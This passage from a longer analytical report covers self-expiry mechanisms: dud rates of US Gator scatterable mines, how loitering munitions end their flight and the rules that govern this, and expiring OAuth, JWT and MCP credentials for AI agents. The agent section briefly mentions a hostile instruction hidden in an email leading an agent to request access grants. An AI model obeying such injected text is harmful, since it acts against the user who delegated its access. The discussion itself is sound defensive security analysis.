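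The rates of 1.7 and 1.0 percent are rough minimums. They compare duds from one sector with mines from the whole war, including the many Gator mines that aircraft dropped around suspected missile sites in Iraq. Any duds in the other six sectors, in Iraq or still under the sand would raise the rates. The rates could also be too high, because CMS may have misidentified some items and US forces may have used more mines than they recorded. The Army, for example, was unsure whether it had laid two minefields that do not appear in the totals.

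Pentagon experts suggested to GAO that US forces might have used many thousands more mines than they reported, but even that would not reconcile the 99.99 percent figure with 1,977 duds. At that rate, it would take nearly 20 million mines to leave that many duds, and US forces took only about 2.2 million to the war.

A better defence is that the duds never armed, which would work if the 99.99 percent figure applies only to mines that arm. Going by the Gator tests, about 4,000 of the 116,770 Gator mines would have failed to arm, more than enough to explain what CMS found. However, former CMS employees told GAO that the mines had not self-destructed as designed and could have exploded if disturbed. The defence would also make the claim less useful, because people returning to the land need to know how many mines are left, at whatever stage they failed. Unless the count is badly wrong, the 99.99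 percent figure underestimated that number by a factor of about 100, even excluding the disputed mines.

The count alone does not show that the mines would have exceeded the later treaty limit, which allows up to 10 percent of activated anti-personnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. A minefield can leave a hundred times more duds than its owner promised and still be well within that limit. CMS reported 1,026 anti-personnel duds of both types. If all of them had armed, the failure rate in the sector would exceed 10 percent only if fewer than 10,260 activated anti-personnel mines had landed there, and GAO's figures do not break down the mines used by sector.

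### What the battery leaves behind

Former CMS employees also told GAO that they had seen what they thought were Gator duds explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, when every battery should have been flat for many months. They guessed that the desert heat was responsible. Their account is weak evidence about the cause, and they may have misidentified the munitions.

A mine with a flat battery could plausibly still explode. The parts that set off the explosive remain in the casing, and heat or rough handling may be enough to trigger them. A self-deactivated mine therefore cannot be assumed safe to touch.

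A Pentagon expert told GAO that bomb-disposal teams should leave Gator duds alone for 22 days and then normally blow them up where they lie, from a distance. The 22 days are the longest timer setting, 15 days, plus a safety margin of 50 percent. Waiting protects the team from a timer that runs late, but the team still has to keep its distance because the battery may take another three months to go flat.

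The rule also depends on knowing when the mines landed, and in the Gulf War the people on the ground often did not know. According to an Army after-action report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them. During the ground offensive, units manoeuvred through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about. A Pentagon fact sheet describes the locations and self-destruct times as "next to impossible to obtain" and pass on to ground commanders. Without that information, a soldier who finds a mine can't tell whether it is a dud or has another ten days before it self-destructs. He would have to count the 22 days from the last date an aircraft could have dropped it, and an army that has to cross the area the next day can't wait that long.

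Some commanders were reluctant to mine ground that their troops might have to cross, for fear of hitting their own side's mines and duds. After-action reports recommended a feature for turning scatterable mines on and off, which would have added revocation to expiry and let a commander open a lane when he needed one.

It is not clear whether American mines hurt any American soldiers. The services attributed no casualties to them, but 142 casualties came from mines of unknown type or from other ordnance that the services may have misidentified. GAO said that US mines might have caused some of these. The Department of Defense replied that there was no evidence that they had caused any. The records are so poor that both statements could be true.

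### Gator mines near Shiraz in 2026

In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Gator mines seem to have come back into use after 35 years. Iranian media and Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian journalist, posted images of mines in Kafari, a village near the southern city of Shiraz. Four munitions experts examined the images for the Washington Post and identified the BLU-91/B, the Gator system's anti-tank mine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026). Lascaris said he saw four of the mines. None of the images showed anti-personnel mines, though Gator bombs usually carry both kinds.

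The mines' location is reasonably certain. Bellingcat, which investigates using public images and data, located some of them about two kilometres from the entrance to a reported missile base. The New York Times also verified mines at two spots just over a quarter of a mile apart. The newspaper could not establish who had laid them, when or how, according to Rambler's *Запрещенное оружие*, a Russian-language account of its report.

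The main reason to think US forces dropped the mines is that no other party to the war is known to have any. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026), in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, thought it unlikely that Iran had access to them, but did not rule out that Iranians had obtained or copied some and placed them in the village as propaganda. This possibility deserves some weight because Lascaris was travelling with Iranian government representatives.

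US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, later released a photograph that adds a little support. It shows an F-16 carrying bombs with the type of casing that Gator uses, though several other cluster weapons use the same casing. In OSMP (2026), an online collection of munitions images, an analyst notes that the picture "may be associated" with the mines in Iran. The note comes from Armament Research Services, whose director had already identified the mines for Bellingcat, so it is not fully independent.

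The US government has neither confirmed nor denied using the mines in any of these accounts. Central Command declined to comment to reporters, including for CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. On 3 April, Human Rights Watch wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (*US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran*, 2026) to ask whether US forces had used Gator, and if so when, where and with which mines. It requested an answer by 17 April. In November, *Landmine Monitor* still listed the United States as only "possibly" a new user of mines, The National reported.

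Iranian media reported several deaths. In one case, a man reportedly picked up a mine that had landed near his car (Common Dreams, *'Heinous Weapons'*, 2026). If that is right, the mine harmed someone it was not meant for, but the incident doesn't show whether its timer worked. The mine could have been a dud, or a working one that still had days to run.

These accounts don't show how well the timers worked. A mine photographed intact the day after an aircraft dropped it has failed if it was on the 4-hour setting, but is working normally if it was on the 15-day setting. The video Rambler mentions, of local authorities blowing up what appeared to be an unexploded munition, is equally ambiguous. To measure performance, someone would need to know how many mines were dropped, when, and on which setting, and then search the ground after the deadline.

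Even the longest setting on the mines in the first images, published on 26 March, would have run out by 10 April, so any of those mines still intact after that date had failed to self-destruct. None of the accounts describes a search after 10 April. A typical Air Force Gator bomb of the Gulf War held 94 mines, and the average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres. At the programme office's failure rate, about one bomb in a hundred would leave a dud. At the field manual's rate, every bomb would leave two to five duds, and a clearance team would have to search all 13 hectares to find them.

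## Ending the flight of a loitering munition that finds no target

A loitering munition is an armed drone that flies over an area looking or waiting for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. A scattered mine stays where it lands, so a clearance team with good records knows roughly where to search, but a loitering munition keeps moving. If it finds no target, it has to come down somewhere, still carrying its explosive.

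### What the battery does and does not end

Fuel or battery life limits a loitering munition's flight, and a lost radio link cannot extend it. This limit is more dependable than a mine's timer because nothing has to work for the munition to come down. But it only ends the flight, and an armed warhead may stay live on the ground unless a separate mechanism disarms or destroys it. A buyer cannot tell from a 40-minute flight time whether the munition will be dangerous after it comes down.

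A dead battery makes an electrically triggered mine less dangerous, but it may bring a loitering munition down with its warhead still armed. If the mechanism meant to make the warhead safe runs on the same battery, it can lose power just when it is needed, which is a common-cause failure. The munition therefore has to start ending its flight while it still has power, before the advertised flight time runs out.

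Letting the battery run out also makes it uncertain where the drone will land. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has 30 minutes of battery left when its operator loses contact. Without wind, it could come down anywhere within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. With six minutes left, the area is about 310 square kilometres. A drone that keeps circling its assigned area will land much closer, but one that has also lost its navigation may not.

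### Four possible endings

| Ending | What has to work without a radio link | Who bears the risk if it works | What a failure can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction in the air | A timer or low-battery trigger, and the detonator | Anyone underneath | A live warhead in an unknown place |
| Dive onto a chosen safe point | Navigation, enough power to get there, and the detonator | Anyone who has moved to that point since launch | A dud near a known place, or an explosion in the wrong one |
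| Recovery | Navigation, power for the trip back, a way to land and a way to disarm | The crew that launched it | A live warhead among the crew's own side |
| Disarming before landing | A mechanism that makes the warhead safe and keeps it safe | Whoever finds it | A live warhead that looks the same as a safe one |

Self-destruction in the air is the simplest option because it does not depend on the drone's location, but this also means the drone can explode over a village as easily as over a field. Diving onto a preset safe point avoids this if the drone can find the point. However, an enemy who jams the radio link will often jam satellite navigation as well, leaving the drone unable to receive orders or reach the safe point. The point may also no longer be safe, since a field that was empty at launch may have people in it an hour later.

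Recovery reduces the time a drone can spend searching. If a drone can fly for 60 minutes and its search area is 20 minutes away, it can search for 40 minutes if it doesn't have to return, but only 20 if it does, and less with a reserve for headwinds. An army may accept the shorter search to get an expensive drone back if it is short of drones, but may not if it is short of time. Recovery has the advantage that the people who launched the weapon bear the risk, which gives them a strong reason to insist that disarming works, whereas the other endings put most of the risk on strangers.

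Disarming leaves an intact charge that may be found by a child, a clearance team, or an enemy who wants to reuse the explosive. Disarming works best as a backup, much as a drained battery does in a mine. A sensible specification would include a main way to end the flight, a backup with its own power supply, and a required procedure for when the drone can no longer determine its position.

Three well-known systems end their flights in different ways. Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, hunts for radars without an operator choosing each one and, according to published descriptions, destroys itself if it finds none. The Orbiter 1K, from the Israeli company Aeronautics, can fly back and land by parachute, according to its maker. The operator of the American Switchblade 300 watches through the drone's camera and can call off an attack that has already begun, which its maker, AeroVironment,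 calls a "wave-off." A wave-off is a form of revocation, so it depends on the link to the operator, and it does not determine how the flight ends. These descriptions cover how each system is supposed to behave and do not include how often it does so.

### Unexploded drones on the ground

In Ukraine, Shahed drones, an Iranian design that Russia also builds, have repeatedly come down without exploding, and bomb-disposal crews have had to make their warheads safe. Most Shaheds fly to fixed coordinates rather than loiter, but an unexploded warhead is the same hazard in either case. These incidents show that duds occur but give very little indication of how often.

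No manufacturer, army or clearance body appears to have published a failure rate for the end-of-flight mechanism of any loitering munition, so there are no figures to compare with GAO's disputed ones for American mines. Anyone evaluating one of these weapons has to rely on the manufacturer's word unless the manufacturer shares its test records.

Even a published reliability rate for the end-of-flight mechanism could mislead. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions, of which 600 strike a target, 300 crash early because of jamming or gunfire, and 100 reach the end of their flight without finding a target. If 5 percent of the strikes fail to explode, 40 percent of the crashes leave a live warhead, and the mechanism fails in 2 percent of the munitions that found no target, the launches leave 30 duds from strikes, 120 from crashes and two from failed expiry. The maker can truthfully advertise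 a mechanism that is 98 percent reliable, even though about 15 percent of all launches leave a dud.

The numbers are invented, but a real count would have to separate the same three groups. In this example, a mechanism that works only at the end of a normal flight achieves little. To deal with most of these duds, it would have to survive a crash and still disarm or destroy the warhead on the ground.

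### Whether any binding rule requires expiry

Amended Protocol II does not apply to a munition in flight, because it defines a mine as something placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. A drone built to land beside a road and explode when a vehicle approaches might meet that definition. An ordinary loitering munition that lands because its battery has run out does not, because it was not designed to lie there until a victim sets it off.

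The other protocols to the same convention don't fill the gap. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols. Besides mines, they cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Protocol V, on explosive remnants, is the most relevant because it has rules on clearing unexploded munitions and recording their use. But it applies to what is left behind and does not oblige states to build weapons that leave less. Its article on prevention only encourages states to make their munitions more reliable. Protocol V had 97 parties in July 2023, compared with 126 for the convention itself.

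Protocol V also fits some of these endings badly, because it defines unexploded ordnance as ordnance that "should have exploded but failed to do so." A drone that disarms itself and lands as designed was not supposed to explode, so on a literal reading it falls outside the definition, even though it may still contain several kilograms of explosive.

The general laws of war still apply to loitering munitions. They require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out. A commander who launches a munition that is likely to fall armed on a town may break those rules, but they set no deadline for a munition to become harmless and no maximum failure rate. In March 2026, a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor described specific binding standards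 for autonomous weapons as "virtually non-existent." The Hague Convention of 1907 required torpedoes to become harmless when they missed, but no treaty requires this of a loitering munition that finds no target.

In January 2023, the Pentagon replaced the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The new version calls for testing to ensure that these weapons complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

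The operator's input works like the renewal of a credential, and the engagement lapses without it. When the link is down, no renewal can arrive, so the weapon has to stop. That is a proper fail-safe default for the attack, but the rule doesn't settle what happens to the warhead. A drone that stops searching and falls armed into a field has still ended its engagement, as the rule requires. The directive also sets no maximum time, and because it is a policy rather than a law, it binds only the department that wrote it.

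### What the UN expert group proposed

The nearest thing to an international rule on expiry for these weapons is in a draft by a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), dated 18 December, lists measures that states "should" take to keep such weapons under human judgement and control. One is to limit how long a weapon operates, where it operates, what types of target it can attack and how many attacks it can make by itself. Another is to ensure that people can switch it off in good time "and/or" that it has a built-in mechanism to self-destruct, self-deactivate or self-neutralize.

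The draft takes its three mechanisms from the law on mines but sets much weaker requirements for them. Its "and/or" wording would let a state fit only a remote off switch, which is useless once the enemy jams the link. The draft also accepts self-neutralization alone, which amended Protocol II does not allow in anti-personnel mines. It has no equivalent of that Protocol's failure limits of 10 percent and one in 1,000, so a state could follow the advice with a mechanism that fails half the time.

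Two other provisions of the draft may support expiry more strongly. One says that states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. If the length of the mission is one of those parameters, as seems natural, only a person could extend a munition's deadline. The other prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. A lawyer could argue that a munition with no reliable way to end its flight fails that test, at least over a populated area. The argument would be stronger if makers published failure rates.

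The draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained on 4 September 2026 that coverage depends on what a system can do, not its intended purpose. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a class is covered, even though people defined the class. Harpy, which looks for any radar of the right kind, would seem to be covered. A drone whose operator has to pick every target would not, although it can leave the same kind of dud.

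The group revised its text several times before finishing. On 3 September the chair dropped a paragraph because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another unofficial transcript, records his explanation and Austria's regret at losing a paragraph on manufacturing. In the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

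Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text further, and that the final version no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability and reliability. These are serious losses for expiry, because designers have to include a self-destruct mechanism before the weapon leaves the factory, and its value depends almost entirely on its reliability.

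Human Rights Watch's list of cuts mentions neither time limits nor self-destruction. In remarks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair later told states that the report still specifies how people exercise control and judgement. This makes it likely that the measures survived in some form, but it doesn't show whether the wording "and/or" did.

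The group was able to adopt its report by consensus partly because the report is not binding. Türkiye agreed to it on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Russia said afterwards that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise control. Under Russia's approach, a government could fit a self-destruct timer, an off switch or neither.

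### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The convention's members met in Geneva for five days in November 2026 and finished early on Saturday the 21st. They gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The conference president told reporters that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

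By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. But the expert group had recommended that the conference settle its future work by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

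Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention, Anews reported. Members therefore lost a chance to question one another about existing rules, including those on mines.

The new mandate runs until late 2028. Amended Protocol II entered into force 31 months after states adopted it. If states adopted a binding protocol as soon as the mandate ended and it took equally long to enter into force, it would take effect in mid-2031, and only for states that had joined it. A government buying loitering munitions before then will have to specify in its own contract when a munition must end its flight, how it must do so, and what failure rate is acceptable.

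## Issuing and checking a credential that expires

The rules for ending a software credential are public, whereas a buyer has to rely on the manufacturer's account of how a loitering munition ends its flight. Most of these rules build on OAuth, a framework that lets a user give a program limited access to her data without giving it her password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, describes an access token as a credential with a particular scope and lifetime. The issuer grants the token with the data owner's approval.

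### From approval to answer

Suppose a user asks an agent to read her calendar and list the week's meetings. The calendar sits behind a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The agent sends a request without a token. The calendar server refuses, and its reply tells the agent where to find the issuer and which scope it needs, such as permission to read.
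2. The agent opens the issuer's page in the user's browser. She logs in and approves the request.
3. The issuer sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. The agent must also prove that it started the request, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
4. The agent attaches the token to every request it sends to the calendar server.
5. The calendar server, as verifier, checks the token each time and then answers or refuses.

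The user takes part only in step 2. After that, the limits on the agent depend on what the issuer wrote into the token and what the verifier checks.

### What is in the token

OAuth does not prescribe a format for access tokens. Many issuers use the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura defined in *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (2015) as a compact set of named fields that an issuer can sign. Every standard field is optional in a plain JWT, including the expiry time. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* is stricter and makes seven fields compulsory. The calendar token might contain these seven and a scope:

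| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `example-login` | The issuer |
| `sub` | `user-4821` | The user who approved the access |
| `client_id` | `meeting-agent` | The program that asked for it |
| `aud` | `example-calendar` | The audience, meaning the service that may accept the token |
| `scope` | `calendar.read` | What the holder may do there |
| `iat` | `1796115600` | Time of issue: 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
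| `exp` | `1796115900` | Expiry time: 09:05 UTC the same day |
| `jti` | `7f3a91` | A unique identifier for this token |

The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so subtracting `iat` from `exp` gives a lifetime of 300 seconds. The profile requires an expiry time but sets no maximum. Bertocci's sample token has a lifetime of about 245 days and also complies with the profile.

The issuer signs the fields with a private key that it keeps secret and publishes the matching public key. Any verifier can use the public key to confirm that the issuer signed exactly these fields, but cannot use it to sign anything. A Kerberos server, by contrast, shares a secret key with the issuer. If the agent changes one digit of a signed token's `exp`, the signature no longer matches. Anyone who holds a copy of the token can read it, including its deadline, unless the issuer also encrypts it.

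### What the verifier has to check

Bertocci requires the verifier to check the signature, issuer, audience and expiry time, and to refuse the token if any check fails. The signature matters most because the other fields can't be trusted without it. The JWT format allows unsigned tokens, which list "none" as the signing method. An access token must never use that option, since a verifier that accepted it would let anyone write their own expiry time.

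The audience check keeps a token for the calendar from working at the mail server. It also makes the expiry time easier to rely on, because any service that accepts a token might omit the time check or get it wrong, and a token with a single audience is accepted by only one service. MCP requires the audience check and forbids a server from passing a token it received on to another service. If the calendar server needs data from elsewhere, it must get a separate token with its own expiry time.

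The standards leave the scope check most open. Bertocci says the verifier should use the scope, with any other information it has, to decide whether to allow the request, but leaves the method to each service. Under MCP, an expired token gets a different error code from a token whose scope is too narrow, so the agent can tell whether it needs a fresh token or one with a wider scope.

A verifier can check expiry with a single comparison, but it may accept a token that has no expiry field. *Why does VerifyJWT return success*, an Apigee Community forum post, describes a commercial verifier that accepted a token with no `exp` field. The explanation given was that the JWT standard makes the field optional. A library described in Materialize's code documentation requires `exp` by default, so it would refuse the same token. Requiring the field follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of granting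 access only on explicit permission. Someone evaluating a verifier can test this in a minute by sending it a correctly signed token without an expiry time.

Besides access tokens, many issuers create ID tokens, which tell a website who has logged in. Jones explained in *Clarify meaning of exp claim in ID Token* that an ID token's expiry time only limits when the token can be used to start a session. Some readers had wrongly assumed that it also limited how long the session could last.

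### Clocks that disagree

The verifier compares `exp` with its own clock, which may not match the issuer's. If the verifier's clock is two minutes fast, it starts rejecting each token two minutes too early. To avoid this, Jones and colleagues let verifiers keep accepting a token for a short time after it expires, "usually no more than a few minutes."

Suppose the verifier allows five minutes of tolerance. The calendar token expires at 09:05, but the verifier accepts it until 09:10, so the agent, or anyone who has stolen a copy, can use a five-minute token for ten minutes. If the verifier's clock is also five minutes slow, it accepts the token until 09:15. A token therefore works for its lifetime, plus the tolerance, plus however much the verifier's clock is behind.

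The same tolerance matters much less for a long-lived token:

| Stated lifetime | Accepted for, with 1 minute of tolerance | Accepted for, with 5 minutes of tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes (20% longer) | 10 minutes (100% longer) |
| 1 hour | 61 minutes (2% longer) | 65 minutes (8% longer) |
| 8 hours | 8 hours 1 minute (0.2% longer) | 8 hours 5 minutes (1% longer) |

A five-minute clock tolerance was reasonable for an eight-hour Kerberos ticket. If a team shortens its tokens to five minutes but keeps that tolerance, a token can be accepted for up to ten minutes, twice as long as the team intended.

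Programmers may not know that their code tolerates expired tokens. A library in an Apache repository accepts tokens for one minute after they expire unless the programmer changes the default. The library that Materialize documents also defaults to 60 seconds. It can also refuse tokens that are about to expire, in case they expire in transit, but that setting defaults to zero. The verifier controls both settings, so the issuer may not know how long its tokens really last.

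American scatterable mines are designed so that variation in the timer only makes them explode early, which is the safer error. A verifier's clock tolerance instead makes a token last longer. An issuer can compensate by setting `exp` earlier than the true deadline, by at least the tolerance plus the largest likely clock error. But if access must end five minutes after issue and the verifier allows five minutes of tolerance, no time is left for the stated lifetime, so the tolerance has to be reduced first.

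### The longer grant behind a short token

Users would tire of approving a new access token every five minutes, so the issuer can also give the agent a refresh token. When the five-minute access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the issuer and gets a new access token without involving the user. The agent never shows the refresh token to the calendar server.

If the user's approval lasts 90 days, the agent can obtain 25,920 five-minute access tokens, one after another. A thief who copies an access token can use it for at most five minutes, but a thief who gets the refresh token, and can satisfy any other check the issuer makes, can keep obtaining new access tokens for up to 90 days. A description of an agent's access should therefore include how long the agent can keep getting new tokens, as well as how long each one lasts.

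As with a renewable Kerberos ticket, the access token's short lifetime determines how quickly a withdrawal takes effect. If the user withdraws her approval on day three, the agent's last token stops working within about five minutes. The grant's lifetime, which is decided separately, determines how long access continues if nobody withdraws it.

OAuth 2.0 has no equivalent of the Kerberos rule that sets a final limit on all renewals. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, notes that OAuth 2.0 describes the lifetime of refresh tokens only as "typically long-lasting." Watson's draft would let the issuer tell the agent how long the user's authorization will last and how long the agent may hold a refresh token without exchanging it.

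In Watson's example, the user approves access for ten days and the issuer requires the agent to exchange its refresh token at least every seven days. An agent that does so on day 2 gets another seven days. An agent that waits until day 7 gets only three, because the user's approval ends on day 10. An agent that waits until day 8 for its first exchange gets nothing, even though the approval has two days left.

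The draft forbids either token from outlasting the user's authorization. Watson considered letting refresh tokens last longer and having the issuer check both dates, but thought this would be a dangerous source of bugs. Writing the earlier date into the credential, as Kerberos did with its service tickets, is safer because a verifier then has only one date to check.

Sources disagree about whether the agent should know the longer deadline. *Refresh Tokens*, a guide for OAuth developers, says that issuers deliberately don't disclose it because the program could do nothing with it. Watson replies in effect that the program could warn the user before a background task stops. Watson's argument is stronger for agents that run unattended, and a disclosed deadline also lets an auditor see how long the grant lasts. However, the draft does not require the grant to be short, so an issuer may leave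 it open-ended or state a figure such as ten years.

### Retiring the signing key

A mine with a broken timer eventually stops working because its battery runs down. Tokens can have a similar backup. Bertocci requires verifiers to use the public keys that the issuer provides. Once the issuer removes a key from its published list and verifiers delete their stored copies, every token signed with that key fails the signature check, even if the token has no `exp` or a misconfigured issuer set its expiry ten years ahead.

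Suppose an issuer is replacing its signing key. Its tokens last an hour, verifiers allow five minutes of tolerance, and each verifier fetches the list of keys once a day. The issuer publishes the new key, waits a day for every verifier to fetch it, and starts signing with it. It must then leave the old key on the list for another 65 minutes, or verifiers will reject tokens they should still accept. After it removes the old key, some verifiers may keep using a stored copy for up to a day.

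If the issuer signed with the old key for 30 days, a token without an expiry time could work for about 31 days if it was issued at the start of that period, or about 25 hours if it was issued at the end. This backup takes much longer than the one-hour expiry, just as a mine's battery takes much longer to run down than its four-hour timer.

The comparison with the battery breaks down in several ways:

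- **A battery runs down without help.** A signing key works until someone removes it, so a forgotten key stays in force. Key retirement becomes a fail-safe default only if verifiers refuse a key after a fixed date unless the issuer renews it.
- **A battery disables one mine.** Retiring a key ends every token signed with it, good or bad. In an emergency the issuer may have to interrupt all its users to stop one thief.
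- **Nobody can use a stolen battery to make more mines.** Someone who steals a signing key can create new tokens with any expiry time, as attackers did with a Microsoft key. Expiry then gives no protection, and the only remedy is for verifiers to stop trusting the key.
- **Retirement doesn't end the grant.** An agent with a refresh token can go back to the issuer and get an access token signed with the new key.

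Signing ID tokens with one key and access tokens with another doesn't necessarily limit the damage from a theft either. Bertocci warns that a verifier cannot tell which published key is for which purpose and has to accept any of them. A thief can therefore forge either kind of token by stealing whichever key is least protected.

The same verifier also checks both key retirement and expiry, so one fault can defeat both. If its programmer left out the signature check, anyone can write a new expiry time and retiring a key has no effect. Testing the issuer's key schedule will not reveal the omission. This is a common-cause failure, like that of a mine whose timer and trigger depend on the same battery.

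### Access for one action at a time

Many agents today work with credentials much cruder than a refresh token. TechStackups describes the usual shortcut, in which a developer pastes several service keys and a database password into a file and gives it to the agent. The agent can then use any of them for any purpose until someone remembers to replace them. This is standing access, which remains in place even when no one is using it.

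A just-in-time grant separates an agent's identity from its permissions. The identity is lasting and shows which program is making a request, but gives no access by itself. Before the agent takes an action, such as sending a report to a client, it describes the action and requests permission. A policy service checks the request against the organization's rules and what the user delegated, and may ask a person. If the request is approved, the issuer creates a grant that covers that action for a few minutes. The system removes the grant once the action is complete, and the expiry time ends it if the removal fails.

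An agent that takes 12 actions a day, each needing a five-minute grant, has live access for at most an hour a day. Someone who copies its credentials at a random moment finds a working grant about 4 percent of the time, whereas a copied standing key always works. The advantage shrinks if the attacker controls the agent itself, since he can request a grant at any time. A hostile instruction hidden in an email can have the same effect if the agent follows it. In both cases the protection comes from the policy decision, and the short lifetime adds little.

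In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for deciding whether to authorize an agent each time it calls a tool, rather than trusting a broad credential from the start of the task. A valid token shows that the agent holds a credential, but not that its current action is within what the user delegated. After reviewing 89 sources, they found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace each consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They count enforcement at the moment of action among the main unsolved problems.

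Some designs keep the credential away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes one called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardized description of an operation. A separate custodian holds the service's credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself, so an attacker who copies everything in the agent's memory gets no reusable key.

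In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026), Kim and Kim describe a working system they built, which shows how the lifetimes can fit together. The user asks an authorization service for a session key and says how far she trusts the agent. The service looks up the limits for that level, creates the key and gives her its identifier, which she passes to the agent. The agent can collect the key only once. To log in, it uses the key to compute a response to a random number from the website. The website checks the response with a copy of the key from the authorization service, so the agent never sends it the key.

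| Trust in the agent | Last possible use after the key is created | Time allowed from first use |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 day | 2 hours |
| Medium | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| Low | 6 hours | 5 minutes |

Two limits are useful because nobody knows exactly when an agent will start. A single five-minute limit from creation might run out before the agent reaches the website, and a single six-hour limit would leave it logged in for most of a working day. With both limits, a low-trust agent can start at any point in the six hours and then has five minutes.

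Kim and Kim also describe the shorter limit as the time before the agent must authenticate again. If the website lets the agent do that with the same key, five minutes is only the interval between logins, and the real lifetime is six hours. Anyone adopting such a design should settle whether the key can be reused before quoting the shorter figure. The design is only partly just-in-time, since the user approves an agent and a set of data in advance rather than each action.

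### What current agent standards require

In IETF and MCP documents, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that issuers should keep access tokens short-lived, so short lifetimes are recommended but not required, and it gives no figure. This guidance is in MCP's revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, described as current in September.

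| Document | What it requires | What it recommends or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, on JWTs | The verifier must refuse a token once its `exp` time has passed | A token may have no `exp`, and the verifier may allow a few minutes of tolerance |
| Bertocci, on JWT access tokens | Every token must have an `exp`, and the verifier must check it | The verifier may allow a few minutes of tolerance |
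| Model Context Protocol | A server that supports authorization must check the audience and refuse expired tokens | Issuers should keep access tokens short-lived, and a server need not support authorization at all |
| Watson, a draft | Neither token may outlast the user's authorization | The authorization may be open-ended |

None of the four sets a maximum lifetime, so a product can comply with all of them and still issue tokens that last a year.

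MCP is stricter about refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on a user's laptop. The issuer must replace a public client's refresh token at each exchange. If a thief and the real agent both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that the issuer has already replaced, which reveals the theft. Replacing the token doesn't shorten the grant, though. If the real agent has stopped running, the thief can keep exchanging tokens until the authorization ends.

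The July revision also explains how an agent can ask for a refresh token. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this is because agents' tasks can run for long periods across several systems. The issuer decides whether to grant the request, and it should be careful because a program reports its own details when it registers. A malicious program could get long-lived access by falsely claiming to need refresh tokens, as a Model Context Protocol proposal acknowledges.

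A larger gap is in tools that run on the user's own machine. When an agent communicates with such a tool through the machine's standard input and output instead of over the web, the MCP specification recommends that the tool take its credentials from its local environment and not use MCP's authorization rules. Those credentials are often the pasted-in keys that TechStackups describes. An organization could follow the specification closely, use five-minute tokens for every remote server, and still have keys that never expire on its developers' laptops.

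*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by IETF participants Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), proposes ways of applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. According to API Evangelist's summary of the same title, each agent gets exactly one identifier, and short-lived credentials prove that a running program is entitled to use it. OAuth handles the delegation from the user. The identifier provides the lasting identity that a just-in-time grant needs. An IETF working group adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by September 2026.

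*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) covers requests that pass from one service to the next inside a company's systems. The draft extends transaction tokens, which are short-lived signed JWTs, so that one field identifies the agent and another identifies the person or system it acts for, and services later in the chain can see both. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and a similar protocol for communication between agents offer only coarse scopes, so a token that expires on time may still allow far more than the user intended.

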